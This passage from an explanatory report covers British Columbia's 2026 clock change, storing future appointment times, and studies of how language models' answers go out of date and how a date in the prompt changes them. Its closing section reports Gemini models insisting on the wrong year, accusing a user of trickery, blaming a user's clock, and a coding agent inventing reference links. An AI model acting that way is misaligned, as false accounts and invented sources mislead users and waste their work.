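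*British Columbia, Time Zones, and Postgres* (Winslett, 2026) works through the same error for an appointment in November 2026. After the update, the table contains bookings made under both rules, and no row shows which rule applied, so the administrator has to work that out from logs.

The remedy is to save the local time the patient agreed to, 10:00 on that date in the zone America/Vancouver. The software calculates the UTC time from those values and recalculates it when the rules change, so 18:00 UTC becomes 17:00 and the appointment stays at 10:00. Winslett keeps the UTC time in a separate column for sending reminders and finding clashes. PostgreSQL can't generate that column automatically, because it allows generated columns only for calculations whose results never change. Instead, a small program called a trigger fills it in for each new booking, and somebody has to rerun the calculation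 after a relevant update. For log entries and past events, where the exact moment matters, Winslett recommends saving only UTC.

A booking that stores a zone name can still end up wrong. If a town moves from one zone to another, somebody has to change the name in its bookings. A weekly meeting between Vancouver and Seattle can't keep its local time in both cities all year, so the organiser has to choose which city's time to follow. The usual format for exchanging calendar invitations also puts another copy of the zone's rules in the invitation. Darren Coleman, who runs an IT firm in British Columbia, told CP24 that software updates can't correct invitations that already contain the old zone.

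### What happened around 1 November 2026

Google's remedy shows how hard it is to recover a lost local time. Quintet (2026) reported in *Google Calendar Warns B.C. Users as Clocks Stay Put November 1* that Google Calendar began showing a banner in late October about events that might appear an hour late. Google said it would move most of them back automatically, though guests would have to accept the invitation again. For the others, only organisers could choose whether to move the event an hour earlier or keep the time shown, and only in the web version.

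Bell also asked customers to check their phones' automatic time setting and restart the phones before Sunday's time change (Blake, 2026, *Bell Says Check Your Phone Clock Before Sunday’s Time Change*). Two health authorities told patients to double-check their appointments, and Microsoft said some Outlook and Teams events would need changing by hand. Coleman predicted trouble with door locks and security cameras. These warnings are evidence of what people expected, but they don't establish that any patient missed an operation or any door stayed locked.

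Notified, which schedules press releases and investor events, hadn't yet updated its platform, so it gave customers a manual workaround. Notified's *Upcoming Canadian Time Zone Changes* (2026) told them to select Toronto time and add two hours for British Columbia, one for Alberta and the Northwest Territories, and none for Manitoba. A 10:00 announcement in Vancouver was therefore entered as 12:00 in Toronto. These additions are correct for the winter, but Toronto's clocks go forward on 14 March 2027, and from then on customers should add three, two and one hours. The notice describes the method as temporary but gives only a start date, so a customer who kept following it after the clocks changed would schedule announcements an hour early.

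In April, after the last clock change, some phones in British Columbia kept switching to Edmonton time, which was an hour ahead. On 31 October, Quintet (2026), in *B.C. Time Change 2026*, described an iPhone in the province that showed the right time but had set its city to Creston, a town that has long kept UTC−7 all year. A note on the screen said that new zone definitions would install at the next restart, so the data had reached the phone but wasn't yet in use.

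On 1 November, some Canadians reported online that their phones showed the wrong time (The Canadian Press, *Parents cheer, businesses brace as Western Canada ditches the time change*, 2026). Telus attributed this to the way some phones update their time zone information and advised a restart. Rogers reported no problems with its network. The reports don't include how many phones were wrong, or whether those phones lacked an update or only needed a restart.

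### How a copy could show its age

The simplest sign of the data's age is its version string, the release number stored with it. This helps only if somebody compares it with the latest release, and the compiled files for individual places don't contain a version string. Labels can also be wrong. Paeps imported the notes to 2026b into FreeBSD's copy with their mistaken heading. In March the ICU developers were prepared to distribute their own altered version of the data, so two copies of the same release could have contained different rules.

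Testing the server's behaviour is more reliable. Winslett suggests having it convert 10:00 in Vancouver on 1 December 2026 to UTC. If the result is 17:00, the server has the new rule, and if it is 18:00, it has the old one. This works regardless of the label, but the administrator has to know to test Vancouver.

An expiry date would help people who don't know what has changed. The database's list of leap seconds has one. A leap second is an extra second that timekeepers occasionally add to UTC to keep it in step with the earth's rotation. About every six months they announce whether they will add one, so the list is known to be complete up to a certain date, and a program can warn users after that.

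Zone rules could also carry an expiry date, and zic can cut off compiled data at a chosen moment, but distributors generally don't use this. Governments follow no timetable, and a phone with expired rules still has to show some time. A one-year expiry period wouldn't have been enough, because release 2026a, from 1 March 2026, would have expired on 1 March 2027, only two weeks before Vancouver's old and new rules agree again for the summer. Sometimes people learn an expiry date only after publication. IANA's *Alberta's change is actually official now* (2026) records that in June the volunteers knew 2026b would be wrong for Alberta in just over four months. The copies already installed couldn't receive that information.

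RFC 7808, an internet standard from 2016, describes a service that lets a program check a server for time zones that have changed since its last request and download only those, each with its version. A phone could have received Vancouver's rule this way without waiting for a new operating system release. The service works only if the server is up to date and the program checks it regularly, and devices still usually get time zone changes through ordinary software updates.

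RFC 9557, from 2024, allows a program to write a timestamp with both an offset and a zone name, as in `2027-01-15T10:00:00-08:00[America/Vancouver]`. The two agree under Vancouver's old rule but conflict under the new one, which puts the city at −07:00 on that date. A program that receives the timestamp may reject it or resolve the conflict, for example by asking the user. It must do one or the other if the sender has put an exclamation mark before the zone name.

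This exposes an error that would otherwise go unnoticed, although the standard provides no way to determine whether the patient meant 10:00 or the original instant. As Winslett notes, the standard explicitly does not cover future local times whose rules may change. It also doesn't help the clinic that saved only 18:00 UTC, because a UTC time is compatible with any zone.

The checks that maintainers rely on can also stop working. According to IANA, an undocumented check called "typecheck" broke unnoticed in release 2025a of the time zone database, and the volunteers removed it in 2026c, about eighteen months later. A newer check had superseded it in 2013, so the lapse probably did no harm. But a check that nobody runs produces no error messages, just like one that finds nothing wrong. Maintainers can guard against this by occasionally running a check on data they know is bad.

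### What carries over to language models

A language model is like a downstream copy in some ways. Applications may keep using it after a newer one exists, and users often can't tell which version is answering. Winslett's test works here too, since asking a model to convert a Vancouver time in January 2027 shows which rule it applied to that question, whatever its stated training cutoff. As with the clinic, a program that saves a model's conversion keeps the old answer even after somebody corrects the model. The program should save the local time and place and convert them again when needed.

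A language model is harder to correct than a time zone table, which holds each rule in one known place. When PostgreSQL adopted time zone release 2026b, the update added nine lines to one file and removed five, which covered Moldova as well as Vancouver (Lane, 2026, *pgsql*). Every later conversion for Vancouver uses the new rule, and no conversion for Tokyo can have changed. A model has no such lines to edit, and it may give the new offset when a user asks for it directly but apply the old one while planning a journey. A single test question is therefore enough to confirm the correction on a database server, but it is much weaker evidence that a model has been corrected.

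Maintainers also can't compare two versions of a model line by line to see which facts have changed. The false date in 2026b has a comment beside it with the reason and a condition for removal, but a model's weights have no such comments. Somebody can find a false date in them only by asking the model a question that depends on it.

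## Measuring how fast a model's answers go out of date

Researchers measure how many outdated answers a model gives, and how quickly that number grows after its training cutoff, by asking it hundreds or thousands of questions whose answers changed on known dates.

### Building the test

The questions need a source that records when each answer was true. Many researchers use Wikidata, a free database of facts that volunteers edit. It stores a fact as a subject, a relation and a value, often with a start and an end date. *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the TempReason test, turns these entries into dated records that fit a minister's term exactly. Each question should use a relation that allows only one value at a time, such as "head of the ministry" rather than "member of the cabinet". *Harnessing Temporal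 Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) describes software that picks out such relations and writes the questions.

The tester then looks up the correct answer as of the model's training cutoff and as of the day of the test. If the two answers differ, the fact changed after the cutoff. Suppose the model's cutoff is December 2025, and Adams headed a ministry until 2023, Brown until March 2026 and Clark since then. The correct answer was Brown at the cutoff and is Clark on the day of the test.

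| Model's answer | Category | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | Current | The model used a live source, or its data runs past the stated cutoff |
| Brown | Outdated since the cutoff | The change came too late for the training data |
| Adams | Outdated already at the cutoff | Older text outweighed newer text in training |
| Davis, who never held the post | Invented | The model guessed |
| No name | Refusal | The model declined to guess |

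*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers about 1,342 facts with complete lists of past holders in this way, then looks for signs of change in the models' internal activations. The test should also include unchanged facts as controls. If a model gets most of those wrong too, it lacks knowledge generally, and its errors on the changed facts are weak evidence that its knowledge has gone out of date.

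The model's cutoff date and the date of the reference data can both mislead. OpenAI gives GPT-4.1's cutoff as 1 June 2024, but *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) reports that in a large collection of facts drawn from the model, the deaths it dates to 2024 become much rarer in the later months. Some developers state no cutoff, so testers have to estimate one, for instance from the verb tense a model uses for dated events. The reference data can also be older than the model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that about 75% of the company headquarters in a set of obscure Wikidata questions were out of date. Wikidata still listed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, though it moved to San Jose in 2019, so a model that answered "San Jose" would have been marked wrong.

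### Early studies

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained pairs of language models on equal amounts of text. In each pair, one model's text ended in September 2017, while the other's included 2018 and 2019. They tested both models on articles from those two years and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next word. The model with older text had 6% higher perplexity on one news collection, 8% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection, and the gap widened over the two years. Predictions worsened fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics.

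A model 60% larger made better predictions overall, but its predictions worsened at the same rate as the text got newer. By the end of 2019, the smaller model trained on recent text was predicting better than the larger one. These models had fewer than half a billion parameters, so the result doesn't establish how quickly today's far larger models go out of date.

Lazaridou's team also wrote 438 questions about who held 22 government posts in 11 countries in 2019. They tested models whose training text ended in each year from 2012 to 2019, and models with older text were substantially less accurate. In another test, the prompt included the relevant news article. There, a model trained on data to the end of 2008 answered questions from 2009 as well as a model trained on one more year of data.

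In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) estimated how much accuracy a model loses for each year between its training and test data. They trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on examples from different periods, tested them all on the same period, and fitted a line through the scores. If the test had changed from year to year, a harder test would have looked like ageing. The slope of the line, which is the average loss per year, was 7.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale (F1) for guessing a US politician's party from a tweet, and 0.3 points for guessing the star rating of a restaurant review.

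Neither task tests factual recall, though. In the politicians' data, Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the reverse was true by 2020. Part of the drop in performance probably comes from that reversal, so a maintainer shouldn't use these rates to predict how fast a model's list of ministers will go out of date.

*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra et al., 2021) introduced TempLAMA, a test of facts tied to particular years. It covers nine Wikidata relations and has a separate fill-in-the-blank question for each year in which a fact was true. Google's T5 model did poorly. Training on news helped, and adding the date to each training text helped further.

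TempLAMA has a weakness as a test of ageing. TempReason's developers found that for 70.69% of TempLAMA's questions, the right answer is the one that is right most often for that subject, so a model could do well by ignoring the year and always naming the longest-serving holder. TempReason includes only subjects with at least three dated facts. Researchers still use TempLAMA to study how a year in the question affects a model's answer, most recently in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026).

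### When the official answers expire

A test's official answers can also go out of date, since they were correct when they were written. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked five widely used question sets against the facts of July 2025. One of them, SelfAware, includes a question about which country is the most populous. The official answer is China, so a model that correctly answers India gets no credit.

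Finding such questions took three steps. A language model first picked out the questions whose answers can change, voting three times on each. Against human labels for 150 questions, it missed none and was right 90% of the time. Software then searched Wikipedia for the current answer, and the wider web when Wikipedia wasn't enough. Human reviewers accepted 89.5% of a sample of 105 retrieved answers. Finally, another language model judged whether the official answer, the retrieved answer and the tested model's answer stated the same fact.

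Jiang and colleagues defined three measures, all of them shares of the time-sensitive questions only:

- **Dataset Drift Score:** how often the official answer differs from the current one.
- **Evaluation Misleading Rate:** how often a model gives the current answer and the official answer marks it wrong.
- **Temporal Alignment Gap:** how often a model matches the current answer, minus how often it matches the official one. A positive gap means that the model is more up to date than the test.

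The last column of the table multiplies the two before it, to give the expired share of the whole question set.

| Question set | Time-sensitive questions | Of these, expired (drift score) | Expired share of whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
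| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The high figure for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, conflicts with the study's other results. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer on 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, including 17.1% on which it contradicted the official answer. It matched both answers on the other 60.7%, so at most about 39% of the official answers can have expired. The remaining drift scores are more plausible, but they could be several points too high because about one in ten retrieved answers was wrong. A set's subject matter seems to affect drift at least as much as its age does. Jiang and colleagues suggest that older sets have drifted further, but Natural Questions has the lowest score, and TruthfulQA has almost the same score as TriviaQA despite being five years younger.

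The eight models, all released between July 2023 and September 2024, were marked wrong for giving a current answer on 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. GPT-4o-mini, which gave the most current answers, usually lost the most credit. On Natural Questions, it lost credit this way on 24.1% of the time-sensitive questions, which lowers its score on the whole set by about 2.5 points. This small loss could still rank a model with newer knowledge below a similar-scoring model with older knowledge.

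BoolQ comes with a passage for each question, and the passages are as old as the answers. GPT-4o-mini's alignment gap was +4.4 points without the passages and −14.9 with them, so the old text shifted the model's answers back towards the expired ones.

### A forecast and where it fails

A maintainer can estimate what share of facts has changed before running any test. The simplest estimate assumes that each fact has the same chance of changing on any given day, however long it has stood, and that facts change independently of each other. If a kind of fact changes every *m* years on average, the share that has changed at least once after *t* years is 1 − exp(−*t*/*m*). For facts that change every four years on average, the share after 18 months is 1 − exp(−1.5/4), or about 31%.

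This counts changed facts. The share of outdated answers may differ, because a model can already be out of date at its training cutoff or can find the new value in a live source.

Many institutional facts don't change at a steady rate, because law or custom fixes the date. The next table compares the formula's results with those for offices that have four-year terms and always change hands when a term ends. In the middle column, the terms end on dates spread evenly over the four years. In the last column, they all end two years after the model's cutoff.

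| Time since cutoff | Steady rate | Fixed terms, scattered dates | Fixed terms, one shared date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12% | 13% | 0% |
| 18 months | 31% | 38% | 0% |
| 30 months | 46% | 63% | 100% |
| 48 months | 63% | 100% | 100% |

In all three cases a fact changes every four years on average. For offices that all change hands on the same day, the average is of little use, and the maintainer needs to know that date.

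The formula fits clock rules less well, because one government's decision influences the next. If each government changed its rules every twenty years on average, the formula would predict that about 3% of governments would change them in the eight months from March to November 2026. In Canada, five of the thirteen provinces and territories changed their clock rules in that time, though Ontario did so only in its west.

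*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) builds a test from a more extreme case, in Vietnam. On 1 July 2025 the country cut its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. Only 127 of the old communes and wards kept their name, type and territory. A model that knew the 30 June map perfectly would have been wrong about nearly all of these units the next day. The National Assembly had adopted the main resolution on 12 June, so a maintainer had almost three weeks' notice, but no rate calculated from earlier years would have predicted the change.

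A better forecast treats scheduled and unscheduled changes separately. If *p* is the chance that a scheduled event, such as an election, changes a fact before time *t*, the expected share of outdated answers is 1 − (1 − *p*) × exp(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is now the average time between unscheduled changes, such as deaths and resignations. Suppose a minister leaves unexpectedly once every twelve years on average, and an election has an even chance of replacing the whole government. After 18 months, the expected share is 56% if an election fell in that period and 12% if none did. The 56% is an average of two outcomes, since about 12 of 100 ministries have a new head if the government survives the election and all 100 do if it loses.

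### Boundaries, statutes and medical guidelines

Most tests use questions about who holds a post or which club a footballer plays for. Evidence on other kinds of fact is newer, mostly from 2026.

Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models on Vietnam's reform, including some of the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. Only 20 showed knowledge of it, meaning they named the right new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform. When the question didn't mention it, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province for at most 11% of old addresses, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 52%.

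The test also separates outdated errors from invented ones. On questions where both the commune and the province had changed, seven small models with no knowledge of the reform got 0–1% right, and 88–95% of their answers described the old map. Where neither had changed, they got 73–91% right. A model could often answer these control questions correctly by repeating the unit named in the question, but the results still indicate that nearly all the errors on changed places were outdated answers.

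*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests models on 115 questions about German statutory provisions amended after 1 November 2024. In one, a tenant emails an objection to an eviction notice in February 2025. The email is valid, but until the end of 2024 the law required a signed letter. Without access to a live source, OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.1 reached the fully correct outcome in 40% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 24%. Many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, so guessing would score about 50% on those, and models applying the old rule would be expected to score lower. The two models got full marks for using the right version of the law in 14% and 5% of cases, respectively. The prompt included an instruction to refuse if the model lacked information. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 times and ChatGPT-5.1 never did.

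A language model wrote these questions, and legal experts accepted fewer than half of those generated for the study, so the questions may not resemble what lawyers ask. Both tested models are also well behind current ones.

How quickly law appears to change depends on what one counts. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) examined 156,650 decisions of Thai courts and found that 50.7% cite at least one provision that the legislature has since amended or repealed. Among decisions from the 2010s, half had a cited section rewritten within five years. But in an earlier set of questions on Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code, only 2.3% of the citations had gone out of date after two years. At a steady rate, each citation would change about once in 86 years. Part of the difference arises because a court decision counts as changed if any one of its citations has changed.

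Counting amendments overstates how many answers need correcting, because some amendments change a law's wording without changing the rule. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 models either the text in force when a court decided a case or today's text. With today's text, the models scored 0.45 points lower out of 10 on 428 questions where the rule had changed, but no lower on 331 questions where only the wording had changed.

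Most legal tests can't detect this kind of error. The same researchers audited 53 tests from 19 jurisdictions. Of these, 44 cite statutes in at least part of their official answers, but none grades a model on which version of the law it used. If a test's official answers are old, a model that applies repealed law can get full marks.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 721 multiple-choice questions about differences between successive medical guidelines from the same professional bodies. Each question offers the newer recommendation, the older one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the newer recommendation 70.7% of the time, the older one 15.1% and a wrong answer 2.9%. It was therefore about five times as likely to choose the outdated recommendation as a wrong answer. For Llama-3.1-8B,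 a much smaller model from Meta, the shares were 54.9%, 25.3% and 14.0%.

Accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that this is because the training text contains fewer mentions of recent guidelines, as with British Columbia's new clock rule. When a question asked for the older recommendation by year, the models' accuracy was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the newer one. A society's new guideline doesn't repeal the old one the way a new law can, and a doctor may have good reason to follow the earlier recommendation, so "outdated" is a looser label for guidelines than for statutes.

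There is little evidence on tax. The six statutes behind the German questions include the Fiscal Code and the Income Tax Act, but Prior and colleagues don't report results for each statute. Akarajaradwong and colleagues list one test that tracks versions of French tax law. Neither group reports how quickly answers about tax thresholds or allowances go out of date.

None of these studies tests clock rules, although the time zone database would make such a test easy. A tester could convert the same list of dates and times with releases 2026a and 2026b. Where the results differ, as for Vancouver in January 2027, an answer that matches only the older release is outdated, and one that matches neither is wrong in some other way. Where the results agree, as for Vancouver in July, the question serves as a control.

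## Telling the model the date, and newer answers it holds but does not give

The simplest way to reduce outdated answers is to state today's date in the prompt. Whether this helps depends on what the model learned in training, because the date can change which of several learned facts the model gives but does not supply new ones.

### The year a model states and the year it implies

A language model has no clock, so what it writes about the present depends on its training text or its prompt. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues used two methods to measure which year a model treats as current.

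The researchers inferred the implied year from verb tense. They gave a model the opening words "In 2025 there", recorded the probability of each possible next word, and repeated this for many other years. "Was" and "were" are more likely after a year well in the past, and "is", "are" and "will" are more likely after a later year. The implied year is the first one for which the present and future forms together are more probable than the past forms. The stated year is the average of the years a model gives when asked for the current year in ten different wordings, such as "As of today, what is the year?"

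The two come from different stages of training. Developers first train a base model on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it on examples of requests and good replies. The implied year forms in the first stage and follows the tenses in the text. OLMo2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, was trained on two bodies of text in turn during that stage, and its implied year moved from 2021 to 2023 when it reached the second. Simple counts of which verbs follow which years also shifted in that direction between the two bodies of text.

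The same model states a consistent year only after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, its answers to the ten wordings averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Afterwards, all ten answers were 2023. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with every year in the examples shifted by a fixed amount, the stated year shifted with them.

### Estimating a cutoff that nobody has published

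The implied year follows the training text, so it can be used to estimate the training cutoff. Across 13 base models with known cutoffs, the estimate was off by 0.85 years on average. It was too early for eight models, too late for one and exact for four. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years, but gave an estimate of January 2029 for a model whose data ended in December 2023.

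An earlier method, from *Dated Data* (2024), was off by 2.71 years on the same models. Cheng, Marone and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well a model predicted each version. They took the month the model predicted best, the one with the lowest perplexity, as its effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

The comparison is a little unfair to this method, which was designed to find the version of a source that a model predicts best. That version can be much older than the model's latest training data. The training data of one model, RedPajama, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model best predicted the pages as they stood in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues found that over 80% of the Wikipedia text in its data came from versions older than 2023. New crawls of the web pick up many old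 copies of pages, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ by a few characters. The method was only six months off where the developers had deliberately included a dated copy of Wikipedia three times.

A maintainer can use verb tense to estimate roughly when the data ends, and the Wikipedia test to estimate which period's facts are likely to dominate. The two estimates can be years apart, as van Adrichem and colleagues also found when they asked OLMo2 models about 18 recurring facts, such as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics. The base models' tenses implied 2023 or 2024, but only 4% of their answers were correct for 2023, while 81% had been correct in earlier years. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the time.

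### What a date in the prompt changes

Some developers already supply the date. Meta's Llama 3 models, for example, have it in the system prompt, the standing text that comes before a conversation. Van Adrichem's team tested the effect of such a line by putting "The current year is" in the system prompt, followed by each year from 1900 to 2250 in turn.

The stated year was easier to change than the implied year. A version of OLMo2-1B whose fine-tuning examples had included a line of this kind stated the target year in 94.6% of the 351 cases, compared with 50.7% for a version without such examples. The implied year matched the target in only 1.7% of cases for the first version and 1.4% for the second.

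The team also tried changing the weights, by fine-tuning on examples with shifted years or by directly editing a small part of the model. In each cell of the table, the first year is OLMo2-1B's explicit answer and the second is the year its verb tenses implied.

| Target year | Date in the prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit aimed at the stated year | Edit aimed at the implied year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
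| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Fine-tuning on shifted years moved the implied year exactly to the target in one of eight versions and close to it in a few others, all with targets near the present. Each edit moved the year it was aimed at to within six years of the target and barely changed the other. The researchers attribute this to the two years depending on different computations inside the model. They traced the implied year to a consistent place, the part of the prompt that contains the year, but found no such place for the stated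 year.

The 1.7% figure understates how well the prompt works for ordinary use. It represents six matches out of 351, and all six must be for target years from 2019 to 2030, because the implied year never left that range. The prompt therefore worked for about half of those twelve years, and most operators need to move a model forward by a year or two. Results for newer models vary widely. Across nine Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 models, the implied year matched the target in 0.3% to 53.3% of cases. Qwen3.5-27B did best and also stated the right year every time, but larger models weren't consistently better.

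Asking a model for the current year is a poor way to test a date prompt, because the model can repeat the date correctly and still write about last year in the future tense. Neither the year it gives nor the tense it uses shows whether the prompt changes the facts it states, such as the name of a minister.

### Models that hold both the old fact and the new one

In the earlier example, Adams headed the ministry until 2023, Brown headed it until March 2026, and Clark has headed it since. If a model with training data up to December 2025 answers "Adams", that data probably also contains Brown's name many times. If so, the right prompt might get the model to answer "Brown".

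*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that this can work. The researchers used Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Meta's LLaMA2-70B had data up to September 2022, but its answers fitted 2019 best. The researchers added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, along with five sample questions and their 2022 answers. The model's score against the 2022 answers, which measures overlap in wording on a 100-point scale, rose from 17.2 to 27.4. Fine-tuning on 2022 answers raised it to 27.9 without a date in the prompt.

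The gain doesn't seem to come from new facts the model learned during fine-tuning. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages than the training questions, and the model improved no more on test questions that resembled the training ones. Fine-tuning on answers from randomly chosen years didn't move the model towards the present. Still, the model scored about 27, so most of its answers remained wrong for 2022. It scored better when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it towards 2010, 2015 or 2019 than towards 2022 or 2023.

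Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tried to separate individual facts a model lacks from those it holds but ranks second. They call the second case parametric temporal conflict. By their definition, it occurs when a model assigns a higher probability to the earlier office-holder's name than to the later one's on a plain question such as "Who is the head of state of France?", but favours the later name when the question includes a date from the later holder's term.

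Their test set has 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024, taken from Wikidata. It covers heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. Software checked that each earlier holder had served at least 180 days and that the handover took place within 60 days. The researchers had not finished checking a sample by hand when they published.

To exclude facts that a model had never learned, they also required the model, when given the date, to assign the later name an average log-probability of at least −3 per token (a word or part of a word). That is a probability of about 5% per token. For the smallest model, 28% of the records passed, and for Llama-3.1-8B, 66% did.

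| Model | Conflicts among records that passed the filter | Conflicts resolved by a date before the question | Conflicts resolved by asking for the current fact | Later name written out, with a date before the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 4.1% | 61% | 42% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.1% | 78% | 28% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 8.5% | 79% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.3% | 81% | 19% | 1% |

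All four are small open base models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights and no fine-tuning for answering questions. The rates describe this test set and don't estimate how often users meet the problem, partly because the set pairs each office-holder with their successor, however long ago the change was. One record pairs Nicolas Sarkozy with François Hollande, who left office in 2017, so a model that prefers Hollande on the plain question passes with an outdated answer.

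The recovery rates of 61% to 81% are also less impressive than they sound. The researchers selected these records because one dated wording ("As of 2013, who was...") had produced the later name, so it isn't surprising that a second ("In 2013: Who is...") usually did too. "Resolved" means only that the later name scored higher than the earlier one. When the models wrote their own answers to a sample of these questions, adding a date produced the later name at most 15% of the time, and two of the four models did better without the date. Base models often answer with something other than a name, for instance that the head of state of Sri Lanka is the President. A fine-tuned model would probably do better, but these figures don't show that.

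In the study, Llama-3.1-8B preferred the earlier holder on about 4,700 of the 8,746 records, but only 596 of these met the full definition of a conflict. For the rest, either the model couldn't produce the later name with enough confidence or the date did not change its preference.

Naming a date in the prompt worked much better than the instruction "Answer with the current, most up-to-date fact", probably because the training text is full of dates and rarely marks a fact as the latest. The date also did little harm, leaving the preferred name unchanged in 93% to 98% of control records. Hossain and colleagues trained a detector to find conflicts from the model's internal state, but its AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Operators therefore can't use it to pick out the questions that need a date, and may as well put the date in every prompt. A list of conflicts found in one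 model doesn't carry over to another either. Of the 1,287 records on which at least one of the four models was in conflict, only six were in conflict for all four.

The dates in these tests always fell within the later holder's term. In everyday use, an operator would give today's date, which may be a year or more after the training data ends. The weaker results for 2022 and 2023 in *Set the Clock* suggest that such a date will help less.

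### How a date changes the answer

Hossain's team used a technique called activation patching to find where in the model the date has its effect. A model passes a prompt through a stack of layers, 28 or 32 in these models, and each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token. Patching works as follows:

1. Run the model on the question with a date, and save the numbers for the prompt's last token at one layer.
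2. Run the model on the plain question, up to the same layer.
3. Replace the numbers for the last token with the saved ones, and let the remaining layers run.
4. Check whether the model now prefers the later name.

Patching at the best layer for each model changed the answer in 72% to 85% of conflicts, while patching in roughly the first 60% of the layers had almost no effect. This places the effect in the upper layers but doesn't locate the old preference very precisely, because by then the saved numbers may already contain the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B the best layer was the last one, where a successful patch is close to copying the output.

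A second experiment gives better evidence of a stored preference. The researchers averaged the change that a date makes to these numbers over many conflicts, then added that average when the models answered questions without a date. The models then gave the later name in 29% to 62% of conflicts, compared with 18% to 31% after a random change of the same size. Putting a date in the prompt worked better on every model, so the experiment helps explain the behavior but isn't a useful fix.

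The newest study, *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (November 2026), traces how four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights process the year in prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". It includes only facts for which a model gave different, correct answers for at least two different years, so the model held more than one value for each fact.

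The year affects the answer by two routes. In the early and middle layers, the tokens of the name "Cristiano Ronaldo" take in information from the year, and their activations shift toward the club he played for then. From the middle layers on, the last token of the prompt also takes in information directly from the year. To separate the routes, the researchers allowed only chosen tokens to take in information directly from the year. Each route raised the correct answer's score when it was the only one open, and the two effects added up to within 7% of the effect with both open. The route through the name supplied 64% to 75% of the combined effect for questions about political offices and 20% to 46% for questions about sports teams.

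The year can influence the answer through the name only if it comes before the name, because a token in these models can take in only what precedes it. A date at the top of the prompt meets that condition. But the experiments put the year in the same sentence as the question, and a general statement of today's date may work less well.

### When a model rejects the date

Sometimes a model's output disputes the date. In November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3 (Storyboard18, *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’*, 2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince it that the year was 2025. The model had no internet connection, and its training data ran only through 2024. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, its replies accused Karpathy of trickery and included an apology once it had internet access.

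Users of Google's developer forum had described similar exchanges with the previous version. In *Time craziness from the past*, Gemini 2.5 kept giving the date as May 2024, and described a screenshot of a phone showing a date in March 2025 as "hypothetical". In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model attributed the 2025 dates in a program's output to a fault in the user's system clock. A programmer who trusted that diagnosis would waste time looking for a fault that didn't exist. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, another user let a coding agent add links it had offered as references for statements about a war, and found that they were all invented.

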